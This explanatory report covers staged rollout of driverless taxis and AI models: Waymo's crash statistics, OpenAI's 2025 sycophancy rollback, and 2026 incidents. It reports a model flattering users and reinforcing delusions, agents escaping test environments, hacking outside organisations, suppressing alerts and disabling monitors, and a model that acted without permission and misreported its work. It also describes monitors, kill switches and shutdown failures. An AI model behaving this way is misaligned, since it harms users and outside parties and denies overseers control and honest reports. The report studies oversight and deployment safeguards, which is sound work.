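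The state's rules also don't set out how to restore the commission's permit, which lapses automatically when the DMV suspends its own. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal from September 2026, would let the commission's staff restore the permit once the DMV has acted and the company has shown that it solved the problem.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in the same places:

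| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers over the same distance. All these figures count crashes regardless of fault.

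To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers used police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo used, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading.

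The researchers also had to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A taxi company counts only its own cars' crashes and miles, so its rate is comparable with the rate per driver. Using one crash in 200 miles would make these human drivers look twice as safe as they are.

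The last step adjusts for unreported crashes. A federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers divided the recorded human rate by 0.68. This correction is uncertain because the estimate is national and reporting varies from place to place. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The other two rows have no such correction.

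ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* objects that the average human driver's car may be very old and lack modern safety technology. Waymo cites a study, done with the insurer Swiss Re over about 25 million miles, in which it had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and still 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That is reasonable for measuring how the taxis change road safety today, but it doesn't show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person.

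The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo if it does an unusually large share of its driving then. On the other hand, a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. That can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy in empty cars too.

An outside study found a smaller but still large advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by people. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for crashes serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. The two studies measured different kinds of crash, so their percentages need not match.

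None of these objections seems large enough to remove the difference. On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars are very probably involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Driverless cars can also disrupt a city without hitting anyone.

### School buses

In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta documented six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. The recall was a software update that Waymo had finished installing in November.

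The violations continued. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Neither fact is enough to tell whether the update worked. The period after the update was longer than the period before it, and the fleet was growing, so there could be more violations in total even if each car committed fewer. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally before and after the update.

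Some failures involved human error as well as software. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* describes a January 2026 case in which a car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present. The same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

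### The power cut of December 2025

When a fire cut the power in much of San Francisco, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars stalled at junctions. Head Topics reports that the cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. Waymo shut down the service.

Waymo later explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time, and the requests piled up.

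Requests for help can quickly exceed what a company's staff can handle. Suppose, for example, that 800 cars each ask for help once every two hours and each request takes a minute. Seven people can handle the resulting 400 minutes of work an hour. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, there are 9,600 requests an hour and the company needs 160 people. Testing one car at a junction with its traffic lights out would not reveal the problem, because that car would get its answer at once. Human drivers also slow down in a power cut, but they don't all depend on the same office for help.

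California's 2026 rules address part of this problem. Companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic request. A stuck car can't follow that instruction, so remote staff must also be able to let an emergency worker move it. A city could rehearse these procedures by having a company handle calls from several junctions at once during a simulated power cut.

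### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began offering passengers driverless rides on California freeways in November 2025. In spring 2026 its cars entered closed construction zones in the Phoenix and San Francisco areas at least 13 times in five weeks. The company stopped freeway rides in May, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

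On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, although it continues testing with people behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

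Waymo said that the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV was still right to take them seriously, because a car travelling at freeway speed could easily kill a road worker. Waymo's crash record is weak evidence of its safety on freeways, because its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. The ban was narrower than Cruise's suspension because it let Waymo continue on surface streets, where there was much better evidence that it was safe.

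### The rule of three

Deaths matter most, but they are too rare to guide a rollout. Suppose each trial has a chance *p* of a bad event, and the trials are independent. The chance of no event in *n* trials is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

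$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. The same rule gave the figure of 45,000 clean insurance claims needed to rule out a serious failure rate of one in 15,000.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to driverless cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, a company needs

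$$\frac{3}{1.09} \times 100\text{ million} \approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12 and a half years.

Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but it does not pass this test. People have died in crashes involving its cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver ran into stopped traffic. Even one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, whoever was at fault. The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. Proving that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, rather than no worse, would take more than ten billion miles.

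### Signs that appear sooner

A company has to decide whether to add streets long before it has driven that far, so it needs to watch events that happen more often. Dividing 3 by each of the human rates above gives the distance without an event that would match human drivers:

| Event | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.9 million |
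| Crash with a serious injury or death | 14 million |
| Death (national rate) | 275 million |

Even the mileage in the first row is 16 times the 50,000 driverless test miles that California requires. A car that crashed five times as often as the human benchmark would still have about a 39% chance of completing those 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The mileage requirement can reveal frequent problems, such as a car that stops for no reason several times a day, but it can't show that the car is as safe as a human driver. The DMV has to judge that from the safety case and from what happens after it issues the permit.

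Events without injuries can give an even earlier warning. Suppose one in 5,000 illegal passes of a school bus injures a child. A company that waits for an injury should expect about 5,000 illegal passes first, while one that counts the passes can act after the first few. Counting near misses, blocked fire engines and entries into construction zones is useful for the same reason.

The event has to be connected to the harm, though. A car might brake hard less often because it sees hazards earlier, or because it fails to notice some. A company could also reduce the number of stalled cars by making them less cautious, which might cause more crashes. So frequent events are good reasons to stop or investigate, but a fall in one of them is weaker evidence that expansion is safe. As with faults in software, the total matters as well as the rate. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from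 driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though the rate per mile was falling.

### What a software update does to the record

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover several years and many versions of its software. The company combines the miles because dividing them by version would leave too few for a useful comparison. The combined record is a fair measure of the service's overall effect on road safety, but it is weaker evidence about the safety of the newest version.

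If every update erased the record, no company could ever show that its current software was safe, and fixing a known fault would look like a step backwards. If updates made no difference to the record, a company could install a dangerous version and still point to millions of good miles. A compromise is to count the old miles at a discount:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = n_{\text{new}} + w\,n_{\text{old}}$$

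where *w* is between 0 and 1. Suppose a company has driven 20 million miles without a serious injury, installs an update and drives another million without one. With full credit for the old miles, the rule of three puts the serious injury rate below 0.14 per million miles, which is better than the human benchmark of 0.21. With a quarter of the credit the limit is 0.5, and with none it is 3. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on *w*, and the data can't supply its value. Engineers have to judge how much the update changed. A corrected street map might deserve a *w* near 1, but a new model that controls all of the driving deserves much less.

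Waymo says it tests each new version against set criteria before release. A company can run the version on recordings of old trips, in simulation and in cars with safety drivers, then release it to a small part of the fleet, as a website does with a canary release. Recordings can't show how people would react to the new version's driving. If it brakes earlier than the old version did, for example, the pedestrian in the recording still moves as before.

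A fix for a known fault needs its own test, which can be fairly quick if the situation is common. If the old software illegally passed one in 100 stopped school buses, 300 in a row without a violation would be good evidence that the new software is better. But the cars need to meet those buses on ordinary school days, with children, traffic and remote staff involved.

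## How OpenAI releases new models to staff and the public

A chatbot can get worse in a way that its users enjoy, which can make the problem harder to detect than a driverless car's crashes or illegal passes of school buses. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The update made the model sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for AI that seeks people's approval instead of giving better answers, often through flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

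### The flattering update

OpenAI tested the update in four main ways before release. It ran the model on stored sets of questions on maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff chatted with the model to see how it felt to use, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also ran safety tests, which were mostly for direct harm by malicious users but also covered topics such as suicide. A small number of users then tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by people's ratings and behaviour.

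The new version did well on the stored questions, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no launch test for it. It had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague unease, and it launched the update because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

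The trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal and then judged the result partly by users' ratings. A model trained to get more approval will probably do well in a test of approval, even if its advice has got worse. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Even within a single model, testing changes separately can miss their combined effect.

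The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could tell from users' feedback and its own data that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was fast, but it could not reverse anything people had already done on the model's advice. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, cites Rolling Stone's accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The problem existed before the update, and anecdotes can't show how much worse the update made it.

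In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer second one to a good post-mortem of a software outage. In the second, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when it can measure them only roughly and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce small updates and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers.

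Letting testers' unease block a launch will delay some good updates too. Neither account gives the number of earlier updates that felt off to testers and turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the testers' judgement is. But OpenAI could have kept the trial small for a few more weeks while it worked out what was bothering the testers, instead of launching to everyone or cancelling.

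### How approval hides harm

A rating covers one reply, while the harm from flattery can build up over many conversations. Suppose a flattering model gives a user 10 points of enjoyment every week. It also does 1 point of harm in the first week, 2 in the second and so on, as the user grows surer of a bad business plan. After *T* weeks the net benefit is

$$10T - \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The total is 9 after one week, so a one-week trial looks excellent. It peaks at 45 around week 10 and is back to zero after 19 weeks. Thumbs-up ratings mainly measure enjoyment, so they might still be high at week 19.

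A small trial can also miss rare harms, as with coding agents. If flattery leads to a serious mistake, such as stopping a necessary medicine, in one of every 100,000 conversations, a trial of 50,000 conversations will probably contain no such case. If it does contain one, the user may well have given the response a thumbs-up. If 500 million users each have one conversation a week, there will be about 5,000 cases a week.

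OpenAI first responded by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users eventually notice the harm, but some never do. At Penda's clinics, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to look for help elsewhere. A better test would be to give the model a few hundred bad plans and count how often it endorses them. OpenAI could do this before every release, without relying on users' opinions or putting anyone at risk.

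### Staff as the first users

OpenAI's own employees use some new models before the public does. They make good test users in some ways, because they know how models fail and can talk directly to the people who built them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial in which a model designed to work alone for very long periods took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

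OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions. It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because a series of steps can end badly even if each one looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

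This is how a staged rollout should work, although OpenAI replayed only a few situations and judged the results itself. Staff are less useful for finding a fault like flattery, because an engineer who wants help with code will rarely tell the model about a delusion or a plan to stop taking medicine.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were still under evaluation damaged Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models. Staged rollout normally relies on testing a system before exposure begins, and a hospital's silent trial comes close to this. But an agent has to take actions during testing, so it needs computers, software and sometimes passwords. Those computers are on the company's network, which connects to the outside world. The test environment is therefore part of a larger working system, and exposure starts with the first test.

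Testing can be riskier than ordinary use. Evaluators set tasks that draw out a model's most dangerous abilities, and they may remove safeguards that customers' versions have. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the July agents ran with reduced safeguards. A laboratory also runs many tests, so it needs a gate before the first serious test as well as before release. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the July test, just as San Francisco's pedestrians had not agreed to take part in tests of driverless taxis.

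### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause covered the latest models intended for release and lasted two weeks, while OpenAI strengthened its research environments. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer so that it could first test the safeguards on smaller runs. It cited the July incident and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level OpenAI calls "Critical".

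OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model output it covers, which is a considerable value for *S* in the net-effect formula.

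A month later, on 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in its restrictions and got limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI said this had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

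People who expect a machine to act can take its inaction as a sign that all is well, a problem Bainbridge would have recognised. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run about two hours sooner. A drill with a harmless planted alert would probably have exposed the broken shutdown beforehand.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI also decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one with improvements to the model's alignment (how well its behaviour follows human intentions).

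### Three stages and a halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages for a new model: research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies most on isolation and monitoring. The most advanced models now train with no live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break out so that it can find weaknesses.

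Once employees use a model for their work, OpenAI has to loosen the isolation. IT之家 reports that staff can let the model use more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its internal infrastructure. Safety then depends more on the model behaving well and on live monitoring. The checks before a model moves from research to staff use should therefore be at least as strict as those before public release, since it may get more access inside OpenAI than most customers would give it.

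OpenAI also built Control Room, a new system for stopping research jobs (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Each job has an ID, and whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the ID is still valid. A person or a monitoring system can stop the job by cancelling its ID. The job can continue for up to 35 seconds after that, because the software stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. Stopping a job does not depend on the job's own code, and if Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests.

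The halt is only the last part of the delay:

$$t_{\text{total}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}}$$

Under the August targets, the alert and the decision could take an hour, and 35 seconds adds about 1% to that. OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but it would gain far more by deciding faster. Letting the monitor stop jobs by itself removes most of the decision time, but it also interrupts research whenever the monitor is wrong. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of the halts were false alarms.

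Control Room also only stops the model from producing more output. A program the model already started could keep running, and any files it shared with other agents remain, as the rejected cheats did in Vaid's experiments.

OpenAI tested the new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. The system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had reached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but the designers knew which incident they wanted to catch. The September alert is better evidence because nobody had seen that incident before.

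There is also some evidence that the gate before public release works. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes carried on without asking permission and had misreported what it did. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had promised this kind of decision after the GPT-4o rollback, though it was easier to make with specific test failures than with a feeling that the model was slightly off.

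### What a safety case has to show

OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. California asks driverless taxi companies for the same kind of argument. A safety case must argue that the system is safe in a given context, according to the definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The context is essential because a model that is safe for summarising documents may be dangerous with access to a production database. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to developing a model as well as deploying it, which the July incident suggests is right.

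A list of passed tests is not enough for a safety case. The developer has to explain why the tests, together with the other safeguards, make serious harm unlikely. For an agent that edits employees' code overnight, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts anything harmful | Long, realistic tasks, some of them impossible to finish honestly | It recognises tests and behaves better in them |
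| It can't reach systems it doesn't need | Repeated break-out attempts by skilled people and strong models | Somebody has added a tool or connection since |
| The monitor would notice an attempt | Planted incidents that the monitor's designers have not seen | The agent can avoid or disable the monitor |
| Staff could stop the agent in time | Timed drills without warning | The shutdown depends on the agent's own code |

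The claims also have to be assessed together. Suppose the agent gets past its isolation once in 1,000 attempts, and the monitor misses one incident in ten. If these failures are independent, an attempt succeeds unnoticed once in 10,000 times. If the agent always evades the monitor when it gets past the isolation, the figure is once in 1,000. Such linked failures are a practical concern. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general noted that OpenAI had itself reported finding internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

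OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" that the company has not yet reached, and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are in a test and keeping records that nobody can alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use by staff or the public.

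The guidelines also recommend that several senior managers review each case and that any one of them can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. They further recommend that performance reviews hold the managers responsible for the run accountable for its safety. A veto is a stronger safeguard than the testers' unease was in April 2025, but the managers who hold it all work for OpenAI.

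### Anthropic's approach

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also releases some models to selected partners first, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This exposes fewer people to any faults, and the partners can report them before the public release. But selected partners are probably more expert than the average customer, so a model that works well for them may not work as well for the public. In the Mario experiment, for example, the AI helped only the teams with highly skilled players.

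The two companies initially disagreed about pausing. In August Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held. It has also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). By late September, Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, TechSpot reports.

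### Who checks the laboratory

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Critics doubt that a company competing with rivals will be strict with itself. In April 2025, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers had only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and that it used automated tools. Such tools can shorten testing without making it worse, but they would not have given anyone more time to work out why GPT-4o felt off.

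OpenAI is under some outside constraints. When it restructured, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only its mission, not profit, in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), which has criticised the company's governance, calls this the most important concession in the agreement. But to enforce it, an attorney general has to find out how the directors reached a decision. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company also has legal duties that cover its released models and, in some cases, models that only its staff use.

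OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common industry standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It proposed that companies show they have adequate safeguards before their models exceed agreed levels of ability. InfoCom notes that the proposal doesn't settle how it would be enforced, and that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published on its own models' progress.

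California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and that the July incident was "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state is asking the court to order better monitoring and secure test environments, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

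CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI also pointed to its strengthened safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it has published. Anthropic's similar incidents lend the reply some support, but a problem can be common and still be foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

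The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI reported these itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalties would total about $200,000, so the orders on monitoring and testing would probably matter much more. Using a company's own reports against it could make other laboratories less willing to look for incidents or disclose them. Cruise's false report gives regulators good reason to make reporting compulsory and to punish concealment more heavily than disclosed incidents.

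## Published procedures for staged rollout and monitoring

OpenAI designed its three stages for its own models. An organisation that wants an agent to answer customers or pay claims needs a procedure it can run itself, and researchers have published several since 2025. These procedures put the stages in the same basic order but require different evidence for moving from one stage to the next. Most have not had a real test.

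### Four procedures

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's Gradient Institute, proposes four stages for introducing groups of AI agents that one organisation controls. The stages are simplified simulations, tests in a realistic but isolated copy of the workplace (a sandbox), a small pilot with extra human oversight, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage conflict with those of the previous one, the organisation investigates before going further. The paper also suggests multiplying failure rates from simulations by a safety factor, chosen by judging how realistic the simulation is. If agents fail in 0.5% of simulated cases and the factor is four, the organisation plans for a 2% failure rate in real use.

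A scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents, including one called "validated deployment". Under this principle, the tests and release criteria depend on how independently the agent acts, how sensitive its work is and what it can do. Developers build the test environments, the organisation using the agent decides when to expand or restrict its autonomy, and outside evaluators check the results. The principle covers updates and withdrawal as well as release, but it leaves the thresholds to each organisation.

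*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) offers a checklist of ten questions. Before deployment, an organisation should know the agent's likely failures, set acceptance criteria, rehearse the whole job in a copy of the live system, and have procedures for human oversight and rollback. It should also be able to record every step the agent takes. After launch, it should monitor those records, collect failures that users report, and help the agent recover from mistakes. Later, it should turn what it has learned into reusable knowledge and report how thorough its testing was.

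*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the most exact scheme, which is for agents that propose changes to themselves but would work for other updates too. An update passes through four states: candidate, audit-passed, canary and committed. The organisation first freezes the candidate, then tests it on cases that nobody used to build it. The update must clearly improve results on at least one main goal and keep any loss in protected abilities within a set limit. It must also pass every mandatory check, such as limits on permissions, however high it scores elsewhere.

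Lonkar also deals with unreliable graders. Organisations often use an AI model to score an agent's work, and it may be too generous to the new version. So they compare the grader with a more trusted method, such as a panel of people, on a separate sample. With scores from 0 to 1, the cautious estimate of the improvement is

$$L = \bar d - \bar w - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/e)}{m}}$$

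where $\bar d$ is the average gain according to the grader, $\bar w$ is the average amount by which the grader exaggerated it, *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples, and *e* is the share of the permitted error that this test may use up.

This is very demanding. Suppose an organisation tests its first update on two measures, with 2,000 cases in each sample and a total error limit of 5%. Then *e* is 0.0076 and the two square roots add up to 0.21, so an update that leaves a protected ability unchanged would normally fail unless the organisation tolerates a loss of about 21 points out of 100. Reducing that tolerance to five points takes about 35,000 cases in each sample. With 2,000 cases, the tolerance needed rises with every candidate, reaching 29 points for the tenth, because *e* shrinks to keep the total error within 5%. Lonkar's formula is designed for the most variable scores possible,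 so a less cautious formula could work with fewer cases.

### What has had a trial

Lonkar tested the scheme only in a statistical simulation, with random numbers in place of an agent. Each condition had 3,000 series of ten updates, and about half of the updates were harmful. When the grader overstated the gain by 25 points, a gate that relied on its scores without checking them accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. The gate that checked the grader accepted no harmful updates. But with 5,000 cases per sample, it accepted only 53 to 76% of the good updates, and it needed 20,000 cases per sample to accept them all.

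*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real trial by upgrading a simulated robot's skills six times. In the staged procedure, each new version had to pass compatibility checks, a sandbox and a silent trial before it took control. Installing every upgrade immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. The staged procedure had a success rate of 67.4% and no unsafe activations. The silent trial revealed 40% of the regressions that the sandbox missed, which is good evidence for running both.

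*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) applies a framework to four kinds of work in the pharmaceutical industry, including choosing sites for clinical trials. The framework requires more evidence when an AI agent has more autonomy, could do more harm to patients or takes actions that are harder to reverse. These applications suggest that companies can use the framework to plan their tests, but they are not evidence that the tests prevent harm. The Gradient Institute's four stages and the August checklist come with no trial results.

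The individual parts of these procedures have been used for longer. Hospitals have run silent trials, software companies use canary releases, and Penda introduced its adviser in steps. But none of these publications compares organisations that followed a complete procedure with similar ones that did not.

### Permissions, gates and the right to stop

The published procedures also leave gaps. Lonkar recommends that each canary have a stop condition and someone with the authority to apply it, but leaves the choice of person to the organisation. The table combines the published steps with suggestions based on the earlier cases.

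| Stage | Purpose | What the agent may do | Gate | Stop rule | Who may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Find common faults cheaply | Act on invented accounts | Passes tests of the full set-up, including planted faults | It reaches a real system | Test engineers, automatic monitor |
| Silent trial | Measure accuracy on live cases | Read cases and record decisions | Error rate below a set limit | It affects live work or leaks data | Engineers, head of the department |
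| Human approval | See how people work with it | Draft actions for a person to approve | Reviewers catch enough errors in the time available | Reviewers fall behind or stop checking | Any reviewer |
| Limited live use | Measure results without prior approval | Act alone on a few cases, within hard limits | Results at least match a comparison group | A forbidden act, or too many errors | Any member of staff, automatic monitor |
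| Full use | Keep results good | Act within permanent limits | Regular review | Any earlier stop rule, or a steady decline | Any member of staff, automatic monitor |

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it, because an office might lose a few hours of work to a needless stop, while a late one can do far more damage. It therefore makes sense to let any clerk stop the agent but to require a manager and somebody outside the project to agree before it restarts. The stop control also has to work without the agent's cooperation, and staff need to know when to use it, which was unclear during OpenAI's September run.

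### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop receives 4,000 refund requests a week, averaging $60 each, and wants an AI agent to pay them, refuse them or pass them to a clerk. The numbers and thresholds in this example are invented, and a real shop would have to choose its own before the trial starts.

After sandbox tests, the agent runs silently on 2,000 cases over four weeks while clerks decide as usual. To pass this stage, it must have an error rate below 3% and make no serious errors, such as paying a stranger or refunding more than the order cost. Software can check all 2,000 cases for serious errors. To find other errors, senior clerks review every case in which the agent and the clerk disagreed, without knowing which decision was whose.

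Suppose the agent and the clerk disagree in 120 cases, and the agent is wrong in 30 of them. They may also have made the same mistake in some of the 1,880 cases where they agreed, so the senior clerks check 200 of those and find one error. That suggests about nine shared errors, for a total of 39, or 2% of the 2,000 cases. But one error in 200 is compatible with a rate as high as 2.75%, which would mean about 52 shared errors and a total rate of 4.1%. The shop can't yet be confident that the agent has passed. If the senior clerks check 1,000 of the agreed cases and find five errors, the estimated total rate is still about 2%, but its upper limit falls to 2.6% and the agent can pass the gate.

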